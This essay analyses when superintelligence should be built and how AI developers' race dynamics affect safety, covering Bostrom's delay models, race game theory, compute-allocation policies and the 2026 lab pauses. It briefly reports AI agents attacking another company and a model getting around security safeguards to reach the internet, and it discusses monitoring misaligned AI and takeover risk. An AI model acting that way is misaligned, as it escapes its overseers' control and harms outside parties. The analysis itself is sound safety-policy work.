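Most people care less about a year of life in the distant future than about next year, and this weakens the case for hurrying. If each year counts for 3% less than the one before, 1,400 expected years are worth about 33 present years, while the original 40 are worth about 18. The highest risk at which launching now beats never launching then drops from 97% to about 44%.

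The best delays also get longer. With an initial risk of 20% that falls by a tenth each year, the best delay rises from eight months to 2.6 years. With an initial risk of 50% that falls by 1% a year, the best delay rises from zero to 29 years.

Bostrom then adds two assumptions. Life after a successful launch would be twice as good, which favours hurrying, and each extra year adds somewhat less value to a long life than to a short one, which favours caution. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, the best delay is then 8.4 years. Even this more cautious planner would launch with about a 21% risk of killing everyone, because waiting any longer would harm present people more than it helped them.

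### Moving quickly and then pausing

Bostrom expects safety research to speed up once developers have a working AGI, because researchers can then test the real system and use its abilities in their own work. In one of his scenarios, AGI is five years away and safety work removes 5% of the remaining risk each year until it arrives. The rate then jumps to 70% a year for about four months, falls to 25% for the following year, and drops back to 5% and eventually 2%. The best pause after AGI arrives is about nine months if the initial risk is 20%, and five years if it is 95%.

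If developers could also choose when AGI arrived, the best strategy in the model would be to skip the five years of preparation and pause for 1.3 years once it arrived. Bostrom sums up this strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". By the model's figures, the risk at launch would be about 10.5% instead of 9.4%, and people would get the benefits more than four years sooner.

The advice to hurry depends on the burst of safety progress being just as large after a rushed approach, and on developers being able to study a dangerous system without losing control of it. Bostrom gives reasons to expect the burst, but he assumes its size. If much of it depended on theory and tools that researchers would have built in the skipped years, the case for hurrying would be much weaker.

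In another version, developers start out not knowing the risk and learn about it from tests. A system with a 20% risk fails a test 20% of the time, so one pass is weak evidence of safety, but a long run of failures is a clear warning. The best plan is to launch early if the tests go well and wait if they go badly. In the five-year scenario, the tests lengthen the average wait by almost two years and lower the average risk at launch from 20.2% to 17.3%. In a different scenario, they shorten the wait by about two years because developers no longer have to delay safe systems as a precaution. The tests don't help if a company launches regardless of the results.

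All these models assume that someone can choose how long to delay. Bostrom warns that an actual pause might push development towards less scrupulous actors or into military programmes. Computing power and algorithms might also keep improving during the pause, so that AI advanced suddenly and dangerously when it ended. A pause called too early could make people less willing to accept one when it would do more good. For such reasons, he says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

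### Growth, longer lives and other dangers

Jones studied a related choice in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), in which a planner decides how long to run an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries a constant risk of extinction each year. Bostrom reports that the best length of time depends heavily on how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as people consume more.

Suppose the AI raises consumption by 10% a year, at a 1% yearly risk of extinction. Running the AI for another year is worthwhile as long as 10% more consumption is worth more than 1% of the value of being alive. The planner should therefore stop when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption. Jones's later figures imply that a year of life starts out worth about 4.5 times a year's consumption.

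If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, the planner runs the AI for 55 years, at a total risk of 42%. If each doubling adds only half as much as the one before, people soon have little to gain from more growth, so the planner stops after about seven years, at a total risk of about 7%.

The tolerable risk is much higher if AI also lowers mortality, because the planner is then weighing lives lost against lives saved. Extra years lose value much more slowly than extra wealth does. If AI doubled remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 80, a one-time risk of up to 50% would leave the average person no worse off in expected years. Much of the disagreement over acceptable delay is therefore about medicine. Bostrom accepts that effective anti-ageing treatments from a source other than AI would make much longer delays worthwhile, because fewer people would die while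 waiting.

Slower progress can also increase total risk. In *Existential Risk and Growth* (2020), Leopold Aschenbrenner suggested that humanity is in a "time of perils", advanced enough to build weapons that could end it but not yet rich enough to spend heavily on protection. As people get richer, they gain less from extra consumption and have more reason to pay for safety. Faster growth can therefore shorten the dangerous period and improve the chance of surviving it, even if it raises near-term risk. Aschenbrenner later developed this argument with the economist Philip Trammell.

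Suppose the dangerous period would last 100 years, with a 0.2% risk of extinction each year. The total risk is about 18%. If growth were twice as fast, the period would last 50 years, and even if the yearly risk rose to 0.3%, the total would be about 14%. Doubling the growth rate would be a mistake if it more than doubled the yearly risk.

This reasoning suits dangers that build up year by year, such as nuclear war. It applies less well to the launch of a superintelligence, where much of the risk comes at once and depends on how well developers have prepared. Launching sooner does not reduce that risk unless safety research speeds up at least as much as AI development does.

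### Objections to counting only existing people

Bostrom's restriction to people now alive drew the sharpest criticism. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit objected that even these people care about more than the length and quality of their own lives. They want their children to be happy and the world not to end, and some want to live in a world they understand. A surgeon would ask about such wishes, but Bostrom's model leaves them out. Kulveit also expected people to quote the surgery analogy as a general argument for speed and forget the assumptions behind it.

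Bostrom replied that he does not endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth, but thinks it may be part of a more plausible view. He also thinks philosophers can usefully examine one part at a time. He said that concern for children favours a longer delay and concern for ageing parents a shorter one. He left the wish that the world should not end to a separate analysis of existential risk, which he has not written.

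This is a large omission, because that wish is the main reason to accept a delay longer than those in his tables. Concern for parents does not offset it.

Another commenter called the view "deeply sociopathic" as a basis for public decisions, because it is indifferent to extinction as long as everyone now alive does well. The commenter argued that if earlier generations had followed it, they would have risked humanity's survival for any slim chance of immortality, and people today would probably not exist. The commenter thought almost any politician would be horrified if everyone became infertile, even if they all lived happy lives.

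Bostrom answered that governments come closer to serving their present citizens than to serving all possible future people equally. They spend far less on nuclear waste and climate change than on amenities for people alive today, and they often leave debts to the next generation. He added that the impersonal view in his earlier papers is even further from how governments behave. Another participant cited survey research by Schubert and colleagues, in which people did not rate human extinction as uniquely bad when asked in the simplest way.

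These replies show only that most people give future generations less weight than they give themselves, whereas the model assumes they give them none. In a footnote to his paper, Bostrom also allows the risk to mean the expected share of the population that dies. The simple model therefore treats a 90% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 90% of people. Anyone who thinks the first is worse, because nobody would be left to carry on, already gives some weight to the future.

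Even moderate weight on humanity's survival makes the best delay much longer. Consider again an initial risk of 20% that falls by a tenth each year, for which the best delay in Bostrom's first timing model is eight months. Suppose each person cares about humanity's survival as much as about gaining 1,400 years of life. With the same background hazard as before, the best delay becomes almost seven years, and the risk at launch falls from nearly 19% to about 10%. This delay is still far short of Binder's 31 years, but it is about ten times as long as Bostrom's, and people could want it without valuing future generations above themselves.

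## What can one developer afford when its rivals do not pay?

Bostrom's timing models assume that someone can decide when superintelligence arrives. A single company usually can't, because a rival may finish first if the company waits. If that rival is less careful, not building is worth less than the zero assigned to it in the earlier comparison of options.

### Two developers and one prize

Suppose two developers compete for a prize of 100, which goes to whoever finishes first. Each can pay an alignment tax of 5, which lowers its AI's probability of causing a catastrophe from 20% to 2%. Safety work also takes time, so a developer that pays always finishes after one that doesn't. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning. If either AI causes a catastrophe, each developer loses 50.

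If both pay, each can expect 0.98 × 50 − 0.02 × 50 − 5 = 43. If neither pays, each can expect 0.8 × 50 − 0.2 × 50 = 30. The table gives one developer's expected payoff in every case, first for a catastrophe that costs it 50 and then for one that costs it 300.

| Developer's choice | Loss 50, rival pays | Loss 50, rival doesn't pay | Loss 300, rival pays | Loss 300, rival doesn't pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
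| Pay the tax | 43 | −15 | 38 | −65 |
| Build without paying | 70 | 30 | 20 | −20 |
| Not building | −1 | −10 | −6 | −60 |

With the smaller loss, both developers are better off if both pay, even without counting the harm to the rest of society. But each does better by not paying, whatever the other does, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. The tax is only 5, but a developer that pays while its rival does not ends up 45 worse off, because it also gives up an even chance of the prize. A safety budget of 20 is therefore enough if both are bound to pay, but far too small for one that pays alone.

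With the larger loss, a developer prefers to pay if its rival pays (38 against 20) and prefers not to if its rival doesn't (−20 against −65). It is therefore stable for both to pay or for neither to pay, and which outcome occurs depends on what each developer expects the other to do. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* disputes the usual explanation for why companies don't stop, which is that they are in an arms race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest could even lead countries to a moratorium. In its model, governments choose between pausing completely and racing with a 15% risk of catastrophe, and the loss from a catastrophe can exceed the value of a safe victory.

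When a developer's rival refuses to pay for safety, the size of the loss from a catastrophe cancels out of the developer's decision, because the rival will impose the 20% risk anyway. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* reaches this result in a model of investment under uncertainty. Ordinary investors wait longer when a mistake would cost more, because waiting protects them from it. Waiting doesn't protect a developer in this race, because it would suffer a catastrophe caused by its rival along with everyone else.

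A second developer can ignore the loss from a catastrophe when deciding whether to build only if joining the race adds no risk. If joining raised the total risk from 20% to 25%, the developer would choose not to build once its loss from a catastrophe exceeded 750.

### How much safety the winner can keep

Real developers can choose any level of safety between none and the maximum. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how much safety teams would choose in a race between n of them. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and picks a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s builds the first AI, which succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. When μ is large, capability affects who wins more than lowering safety does.

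A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds, where e measures enmity. At e = 0 the teams do not care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If it lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e. It would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case the cut adds ε to its risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when

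s = μ/(en),

or at full safety if that figure exceeds 1. The risk of disaster is therefore 1 − μ/(en). With μ = 1 and complete enmity, two teams produce a 50% risk and five teams an 80% risk. If enmity falls to 0.5, two teams choose complete safety.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these risks:

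| Teams | Enmity e | Importance of capability μ | No team knows any capability | Each knows its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

In this model, the race is safest when no team knows its own capability or its rivals'. A team that knows it is weak takes more risk to make up for it, and a leader that sees a rival close behind can't be very cautious without risking its lead. Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous, but it can make it safer when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a lot, because the winner is then more likely to be a team that had no need to cut corners.

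The percentages come from arbitrary units, so they cannot be read as forecasts. The model also assumes that somebody always builds.

### Firms with limited resources

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that each divide limited resources between speed and safety. In the model, adding firms makes the race more dangerous because each firm puts a larger share into speed. Beyond a certain number of firms, the expected value of reaching AGI becomes negative, but they race anyway. The same happens in the last column of the two-developer table, where racing yields −20 but not building yields −60. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three economists work, that firms affected by a catastrophe either way "may as well participate".

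Extra resources always bring AGI sooner in this model, but their effect on risk depends on the number of firms. When there are few firms, extra resources reduce risk because each firm can put more into safety as well as speed, so a tax on computing power could make the outcome less safe. Above the critical number of firms, extra resources increase risk.

More competitors increase recklessness in the three economists' model, but reduce it in an earlier model by one of them (Polborn 2025). In the earlier model, the most reckless player alone determines whether a given level of danger is stable. The difference matters for policy, because merging AI companies would reduce the danger under the later model and could raise it under the earlier one. The later model describes AI development more closely, because it includes the choice between speed and safety. But the earlier finding about the most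 reckless player is a good reason not to judge an industry by its average member.

### When firms can respond to each other

In those models, firms choose once. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) instead lets two firms change speed at any moment and react to each other. A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research, rises at a steady rate. The firms are safe as long as the more advanced one stays at or below the threshold. If it goes above, a disaster may permanently end both firms' profits. The firms can race at full speed or pace themselves by advancing no faster than the threshold rises.

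Suppose that a firm that races instead of pacing adds 20 percentage points a year to its own profit growth and takes 15 points from its rival's. If both race, each gains only 5. If the yearly risk above the threshold is constant, the results are as follows:

- Below 5%, the firms cannot sustain pacing, because even joint racing pays better.
- Between 5% and 20%, racing and pacing are both stable, and pacing is better for both firms.
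- Above 20%, pacing is stable and constant racing is not, since a firm would slow down even if its rival did not.

Rivals can therefore restrain themselves without a government if the risk is high enough and each expects the other to do the same. The middle range resembles the two-developer game with a loss of 300.

However, a disaster costs these firms only their own profits. They would race even at a yearly risk of 4%, which is 400 times the limit HSE sets for a member of the public. Fudenberg and Koh find that faster progress in safety research favours pacing, because firms that wait for safety then give up less growth. This fits Christiano's view that a smaller tax is easier to coordinate on.

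### One lab slowing down alone

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) estimates how much one developer could achieve by slowing down if its rivals did not have to. Gan models three labs competing during the period in which AI goes from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. If all three race, the period lasts 18 months and carries a 75% risk of catastrophe. If all three follow a common rule on the share of computing power that goes to capability research, chosen to maximise their joint payoff, the period lasts 69 months and the risk falls to 6%.

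| Restrained lab's share of computing power for capability research | Rivals' share | Risk if one lab slows | Risk if all three slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (racing) | 50% | 75% | 75% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |

A lab that gives up almost all of its capability research achieves only about a quarter of what the common rule would. It would probably lose its chance of leading the market.

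The 75% figure is a judgement from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan set the strength of competition so that the labs would choose to race. The results therefore don't measure how hard real labs race. The comparison between one lab and all three is more informative, and the difference is in the same direction in a version with a 25% risk, which the common rule reduces to about 4%.

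Whether a small act of restraint by one lab slows its rivals depends on the number of labs and the size of the prize. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors expect a credible commitment by one firm to slow the others. In Gan's model, this always happens with two labs. With three, it happens only if the prize is worth more than three times the rest of a lab's stake, and with four, more than eight times. Below these thresholds, the rivals speed up.

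### What a safety budget buys

A developer that can't stop may still be able to make some sacrifices for safety. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* describes a company that can sacrifice only a limited amount of usefulness, such as speed or quality, to make its AI safer. People who want more safety can invent techniques that make the AI safer for the same sacrifice, or persuade the company to sacrifice more.

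Suppose a company will accept a 10% slowdown. Monitoring its AI systems slows it by 4% and removes 6 percentage points of risk, while staged training slows it by another 6% and removes another 3 points. Doing both uses the full 10%. If researchers halve the slowdown from each, the company has 5% left for something else. If it will accept only a 4% slowdown, it should keep the monitoring and drop the staged training.

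Redwood Research, which studies how to use AI systems safely even if they are misaligned, distinguishes two reasons a developer might limit what it gives up for safety. A rushed developer shares the aims of the people who want safety but is constrained, perhaps by a rival a year behind that it thinks would be dangerous in the lead. It will choose the measures that remove the most risk for what it has to give up. It will also do more for safety if its own capability improves, because sacrificing some of that capability is then less dangerous. Rivals weaken this effect by soon learning about advances from products, new employees and conversations.

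The other developer cares much less about the risk but will concede something, for instance to keep valuable employees who might leave. The model still applies if those employees can decide how the company uses what it concedes, because they will choose the most effective safety measures. Evidence can persuade the company to concede more if it merely underestimates the danger, but if it understands the danger and cares more about profit, the employees need bargaining power.

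The model fails when the company is trying to satisfy regulators, the public or poorly informed staff. Suppose a long safety report costs 6% and removes only half a point of risk. Critics can read the report but can't inspect the monitoring, so a company that wants to satisfy them will produce the report first. If they press harder and its budget rises to 12%, the company may produce a second report instead of adding the monitoring.

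A legal ceiling on total risk would avoid this problem in principle, because a company would meet it with the cheapest effective measures. According to the post, such a law is unlikely to work. The post's forecast is that companies will impose a risk of AI takeover of perhaps 10% or 20% a year. Regulators would never permit that if they believed the figure, so any risk assessment that a company passed would probably be inaccurate. If so, advocates should ask for measures that outsiders can verify, and judge each by how much it would reduce risk and how likely the company is to adopt it.

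### What developers gave up in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic weakened a promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The change did not slow Anthropic down, and the company set no date for restoring the promise. OpenAI's April 2025 framework already had a similar exception, which allowed it to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Both policies follow the logic of the two-developer game, in which a developer gives up a great deal by keeping a promise to take safety measures regardless of what its rivals do.

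Some months later, both companies nevertheless paused some work. In July, OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a two-week pause in one kind of training for OpenAI's latest models, and a longer hold, until 28 August, on its largest planned run. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) discloses that Anthropic had suspended external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. The delays were short, and OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra six days after restarting the large run.

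OpenAI gave up more in September. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that it delayed training its most powerful models after one of them got around security safeguards and reached the internet. OpenAI said it would resume when it was confident in additional safeguards, so the pause had no fixed length. Reuters (2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, added that the company had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Google, by contrast, announced a new frontier model, Gemini 4 Argon, on 30 September, though it restricted access at first.

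These pauses followed failures the companies had already seen. A company whose agents break into another firm may face lawsuits, investigations and lost customers, which its rivals would not share. The pauses are therefore weak evidence that a developer will give up much to avoid a catastrophe that nobody has yet observed.

Anthropic's delay is a better test. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would postpone pretraining, the longest and most expensive stage in building a model, by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said that no incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company was also moving more than 100 technical employees from work that advances its models to projects such as alignment. *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (UNN,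 2026) reports that Anthropic had also suspended public releases of new frontier models, and had found and fixed more than 18,000 vulnerabilities in its internal systems.

The sacrifice was still limited. Smaller research projects continued, and Amodei acknowledged that they would recover part of the lost time, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Anthropic also introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to help build the next one. Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days, and UNN attributes the difference to competition and to investors, who had bought shares in the company's record IPO less than two weeks earlier.

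On the same day, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. Lotz reports no matching delay.

Gan's figures give a rough idea of how much a six-week delay might reduce the risk. The risk would fall from 75% to about 72% if all three labs in the model finished six weeks later because they did research more slowly, and to about 74% if only one did. Postponing one training run differs somewhat from slowing all research, and Anthropic could use the time better than the model assumes. Even so, a developer acting alone can probably accept a delay of only weeks, while the common rule in the model adds more than four years.

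### Paying together

Each developer can afford a larger tax when a rule binds all of them, because paying no longer means losing the race. In the two-developer game with a tax of 5 and a loss of 50, a developer free to choose gets 43 if both pay and 70 if only its rival does, so it doesn't pay. Under a common rule, it gets 43 if both pay and 30 if neither does, so it does better by paying.

Companies may therefore ask for regulation out of self-interest, as Bueno de Mesquita told UChicago Harris, because common rules relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety. But Fudenberg and Koh mention critics who think government intervention would mainly protect the profits of established firms.

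Amodei had called for coordinated pacing in September 2026. Fudenberg and Koh report that Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis soon expressed support, and that more than 1,300 computer scientists asked the American government to back an international effort. The call itself did not slow the companies down. Anthropic promised to give independent evaluators access similar to its employees', and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. By October, METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, had agreed to evaluate Anthropic's models and safety practices.

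On 29 September, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company agreed to set up internal controls, a team to check them, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee the results. The companies gave up some money and privacy, but all six made the same commitments, so none put itself at a disadvantage by signing. The accord is voluntary, has no stated duration, carries no penalties and does not limit the speed of development.

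Gan's model suggests this might achieve little. Suppose the audits led every lab to raise safety research from 5% to 25% of its computing power. The risk would fall only from 75% to 54%, because the labs would use part of the added safety to race faster. If the labs also followed a common rule on speed, the risk would be 4%. The accord also depends on outside pressure, so companies have a reason to favour controls that look good to an auditor.

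Amodei concluded in November that only legislation could ensure widespread compliance. A law would have to cover speed as well as audits to have the effect Gan describes, and it would not bind developers in other countries. Voluntary agreements on speed are also difficult because meetings between competitors to set common standards can raise antitrust concerns.

Any agreement also depends on how soon developers can detect cheating. Armstrong and colleagues found that information about rivals makes a race more dangerous, but the teams in their model choose only once, so they cannot respond to what they learn. When firms can respond, secrecy is the greater problem. Fudenberg and Koh consider firms whose new models stay hidden until release, so one firm can build a lead before the other reacts.

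This example uses the same growth rates as before, a discount rate of 15% a year, and a safe pace of half full speed. By their formula, if the yearly risk is 10%, the firms can sustain pacing even when a breach goes undetected for more than three years. If the risk is 6%, a breach must be detected within about eight months, so an annual audit might come too late. Evaluators working inside each company could report a breach much sooner, provided that rivals were allowed to see the findings.

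## Can a limited lead buy enough safety?

A developer that is ahead can delay by up to the length of its lead before a rival overtakes it. A government can make better use of a lead than one company can, because it can slow down all its companies at once, so only foreign rivals limit the delay. Safety researchers then have a fixed number of months to make the next systems safe.

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) puts the United States about 4–8 months ahead of China. If American companies halted, the group estimates, China would need about a year to catch up, because much of its progress comes from American algorithms and from training its own models on the output of American ones. Theft could wipe out this lead. The group says American companies are far from being able to keep a foreign state out of their systems, so a country that raced ahead might have its best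 model stolen soon after building it. Slowing down while improving security could even leave it further ahead.

### Four ways to hold companies back

The group's simplest proposal is a temporary pause, during which companies would have to use all their computing power to serve customers with existing models. The group sees a pause as a stopgap while the government prepares something better.

A government could then set minimum shares of computing power, for example 70% for customers and 25% for safety research, which would leave 5% for capability research. Auditors would struggle to tell safety research from capability research, so companies would have to publish the code and results of their safety work. A company that used this computing power to improve capability would pay for all of the work but share the benefit with its competitors. But the publishing rule may make companies reluctant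 to test safety methods on their best systems. The group would therefore start with a safety minimum of about 5% and raise it once the rules worked.

As an alternative to minimum shares, companies could use only models at least nine months old to help with AI research. AI systems would by then be doing much of that research, so using weaker ones would slow it down, especially when progress was fastest. The rule would also delay when a misaligned model could first tamper with its successor's training.

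The AI Futures Project would ideally cap the risk itself, for example at a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per company per month. Independent assessors with the same access as employees would estimate each company's risk. A company could stay under the cap by slowing down, choosing a safer but less efficient design, or withdrawing a model caught misbehaving. Fixing the share that goes to capability research gives a company no such choice, and most of the time it adds comes early, when the systems are still fairly weak. The cap's weakness is that it depends on the assessors' judgement. Companies would press them for low estimates, and a government could use high ones to punish a company it disliked.

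A cap of 1% a month is very lax by the standards of other industries. If three companies each ran this risk for a year, the chance of a catastrophe would be about 30%, some 3,000 times the annual limit HSE sets for a member of the public. The group makes a similar comparison with American aviation rules, which allow at most one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. It still thinks companies might find the 1% cap extremely hard to meet while AI was improving so quickly.

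### Political will and available time

A country acting alone can probably gain no more than about a year. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026, recommends an agreement that would gain ten years. The company TIMEWELL summarises the scenario's five plans, which differ in the political will they need and the time they could provide.

Under Plan A, which needs the most cooperation, the United States and China agree to a slowdown that each can verify, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Under Plan B, the United States sabotages China's AI programme, which might lengthen the American lead. Plan C requires only that the leader use some of its existing lead for safety work, so the group estimates that it provides at most about a year for that work. Under Plan D, everyone races at full speed and safety researchers get no extra time. Plan S is an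 indefinite halt.

The group recommends Plan A but does not predict that it will happen. Kokotajlo, who co-wrote it, told Axios' *First look* that it was worth recommending even to an audience that would probably not listen. A reader of the announcement doubted that politicians would come to see AI and competition with China as one problem. The reader added that a government convinced of the danger would more likely take over the AI companies than leave them in private hands.

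A long agreement would increase the danger of a sudden advance when the pause ends, because chips barred from capability research would accumulate for years. The group proposes that each side be able to destroy the other's new computing power if the agreement collapses. A one-year domestic slowdown would leave far fewer unused chips.

### A limit on risk and a limit on delay

A country could adopt Plan C without its rival's agreement, so it matters whether a year is enough. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) examines whether a government could promise both to keep the monthly risk below a ceiling and to delay each advance by no more than 12 months. Rivals do not react in the model and are represented only by the deadline. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, takes most of the main figures from an example by the AI Futures Project.

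The example covers much the same period as Gan's model of competing labs, ending when AI surpasses the best human experts. At full speed, this period again lasts 18 months and the risk is again 75%, but here the risk is that people permanently lose control of AI. Gan treats the industry as one lab whose computing power doubles every six months. At full speed, the lab uses 50% of that power for capability research, 5% for safety research and 45% for serving customers.

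The risk in any month depends on what the lab is running and how fast it is advancing:

monthly hazard = [h(F) + k(F) × pace] × e^(−S)

F is the capability of the lab's best model. The first term, h(F), is the monthly risk of operating such a model, which accumulates for as long as the lab operates it. The second term is the risk of each advance to a stronger model, which depends on how far capability rises, not how long the rise takes. Slowing down therefore adds to the first risk and leaves the second unchanged, unless the lab learns something useful in the extra time.

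S is the stock of safety knowledge, and it lowers both kinds of risk in the same proportion. Adding about 0.69 to S halves both risks. Knowledge gained on a weak model still lowers the risk from stronger ones, so a month of safety research makes every later month safer.

Capability rises slowly for a year and then accelerates, because better models do faster research on more computers. As a result, three-quarters of the total risk falls in the last three months. At full speed, the lab exceeds Gan's ceiling from month 13 onwards.

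### The feasibility test

Gan sets the ceiling at a hazard of 0.0492 a month for the whole industry, or about 1.6% for each of three companies. Without any safety knowledge, operating the final model would carry a hazard of 2.82 a month. That is a rate and not a probability, but a month at this rate would bring a 94% chance of catastrophe. The hazard has to fall by a factor of 2.82/0.0492, or about 57. This requires a stock of safety knowledge of at least

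ln(57) ≈ 4.05,

which is 5.8 halvings.

The next step is to find the fastest rate at which the lab could build this knowledge. At its usual 5% share, safety research adds 0.086 to S each month, which removes 8.3% of all later risk. Half of this learning needs no dedicated computing power, because the lab also learns by studying the models it already runs. The other half grows with the square root of the safety share. If the lab gave all its computing power to safety, twenty times the usual amount, it would learn only 0.5 + 0.5√20 ≈ 2.74 times as fast. It would then add about 0.236 a month, so each halving would take 2.9 months and the whole reduction

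4.05/0.236 ≈ 17.2 months.

The lab has 30 months, made up of the 18 that development takes at full speed and the 12 that the deadline allows. But the 17.2 months assume that safety research is as productive as Gan's fitted value. If its productivity is only a fraction a of that value, the lab needs 17.2/a months. It can meet both limits only if

a ≥ 17.2/30 ≈ 0.57.

If safety research is less than 57% as productive as the fitted value, no policy lets a government keep both promises. The government has to commit itself before it knows the true figure, so it can guarantee both only if its evidence rules out a figure below 57%.

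The same arithmetic shows how the answer changes with the length of the delay and the strictness of the ceiling.

| Limit on risk | Longest delay | All-out safety research needed at fitted productivity | Time available | Lowest productivity that could work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gan's ceiling | 6 months | 17 months | 24 months | 0.72 |
| Gan's ceiling | 12 months | 17 months | 30 months | 0.57 |
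| Gan's ceiling | 10 years | 17 months | 138 months | 0.12 |
| A tenth of Gan's ceiling | 12 months | 27 months | 30 months | 0.90 |
| HSE's limit for the public | 12 months | 54 months | 30 months | 1.80 |
| HSE's limit for the public | 10 years | 54 months | 138 months | 0.39 |

A one-year lead cannot bring the risk down to HSE's limit unless safety research is nearly twice as productive as Gan assumes. A ten-year delay might do so even if the research is less than half as productive as he assumes. Making the limit ten times stricter adds only about ten months of research, because in the formula each halving of the risk takes the same time, however low the risk already is. Real researchers may find the later halvings much harder.

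Passing the test does not mean a workable policy exists. The calculation allows the lab to use all its computing power on safety for the full 30 months, which would leave none for building the final model. It also counts only the risk of operating that model, not the risk of the advances that lead to it.

### Learning first, then developing

To show what would be enough, Gan constructs a policy he calls "learn-then-replay". For the first 12 months, the lab stops capability research and gives all its computing power to safety. It then follows its original development path exactly a year late.

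The policy relies on growth in computing power. After a year the lab has four times as much, so it can repeat its original capability research with 12.5% of its computing power instead of 50%. The other 87.5% can go to safety research, which continues at nearly its maximum speed while capability rises.

This policy works if the productivity of safety research is at least 0.69 times the fitted value. At that productivity, the lab builds up 1.96 units of safety knowledge in the first year and another 2.78 during development. The total of 4.74 is higher than the 4.05 in the feasibility test mainly because the last advances are as risky as operating the final model, so the lab must halve the risk once more to offset them. If productivity is between 0.57 and 0.69 times the fitted value, Gan can neither rule out a successful policy nor provide one.

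Learn-then-replay leaves an 8% risk of catastrophe at a productivity of 0.69 and a 2% risk at the fitted value, compared with 75% at full speed. The ceiling alone doesn't guarantee this, since an industry that ran exactly at the ceiling for all 30 months would have a 77% chance of catastrophe, slightly worse than at full speed. Learn-then-replay does better because the hazard stays well below the ceiling until the end.

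This leaves customers with no service for 30 months. Gan calculates that they lose all the value they would have received in the first two years, but only 13% of the value over five years. The five-year figure is small because he assumes that computing power keeps doubling and that better models make each unit of it more useful, so the first two years provide only about 7% of the five-year total. A company with no paying customers for 30 months would probably need public money to survive long enough to provide the rest.

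Customers lose much less if the government can rule out safety research being less productive than the fitted estimate. The version with the smallest loss then has a learning phase of only 7.5 months. During development, customers get 39% of the computing power, safety research gets 40% and capability research gets 21%. Customers lose 4.1% of the value over five years, but still about half of the value in the first two years. The remaining risk is 8%.

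Learning first works much less well if safety knowledge goes out of date. If half of what researchers learned from the first model no longer helped with the last one, learn-then-replay would need safety research to be more productive than the fitted value. A government that trusted Gan's estimate could then no longer safely choose it. This is a serious possibility because a method that makes today's models safe may fail on systems that understand the method.

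Gan finds that a 12-month pause works best at the start if knowledge lasts. If half of it is lost and better models make safety research three times as productive, it is best to start the pause after about nine months, but waiting lowers the risk only from 30% to 27%. A late pause can't undo an earlier breach of the ceiling, and it requires the lab to stop when it is closest to the goal.

### Who gives up the computing power

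A developer with no lead can still move computing power from customers to safety research without slowing its progress. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) uses the same kind of model to compare this with taking computing power from capability research. It limits customers' loss to 11.5% of the services they would receive during the 18 months, or about two months' worth.

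A constant rule can raise safety research's share of computing power from 5% to nearly 15% by cutting the customers' share from 45% to about 35%. Every advance in capability still arrives on time. If the computing power comes from capability research instead, progress slows and safety knowledge has longer to accumulate before each advance. Each unit moved to safety then removes about 25% more risk than a unit taken from customers.

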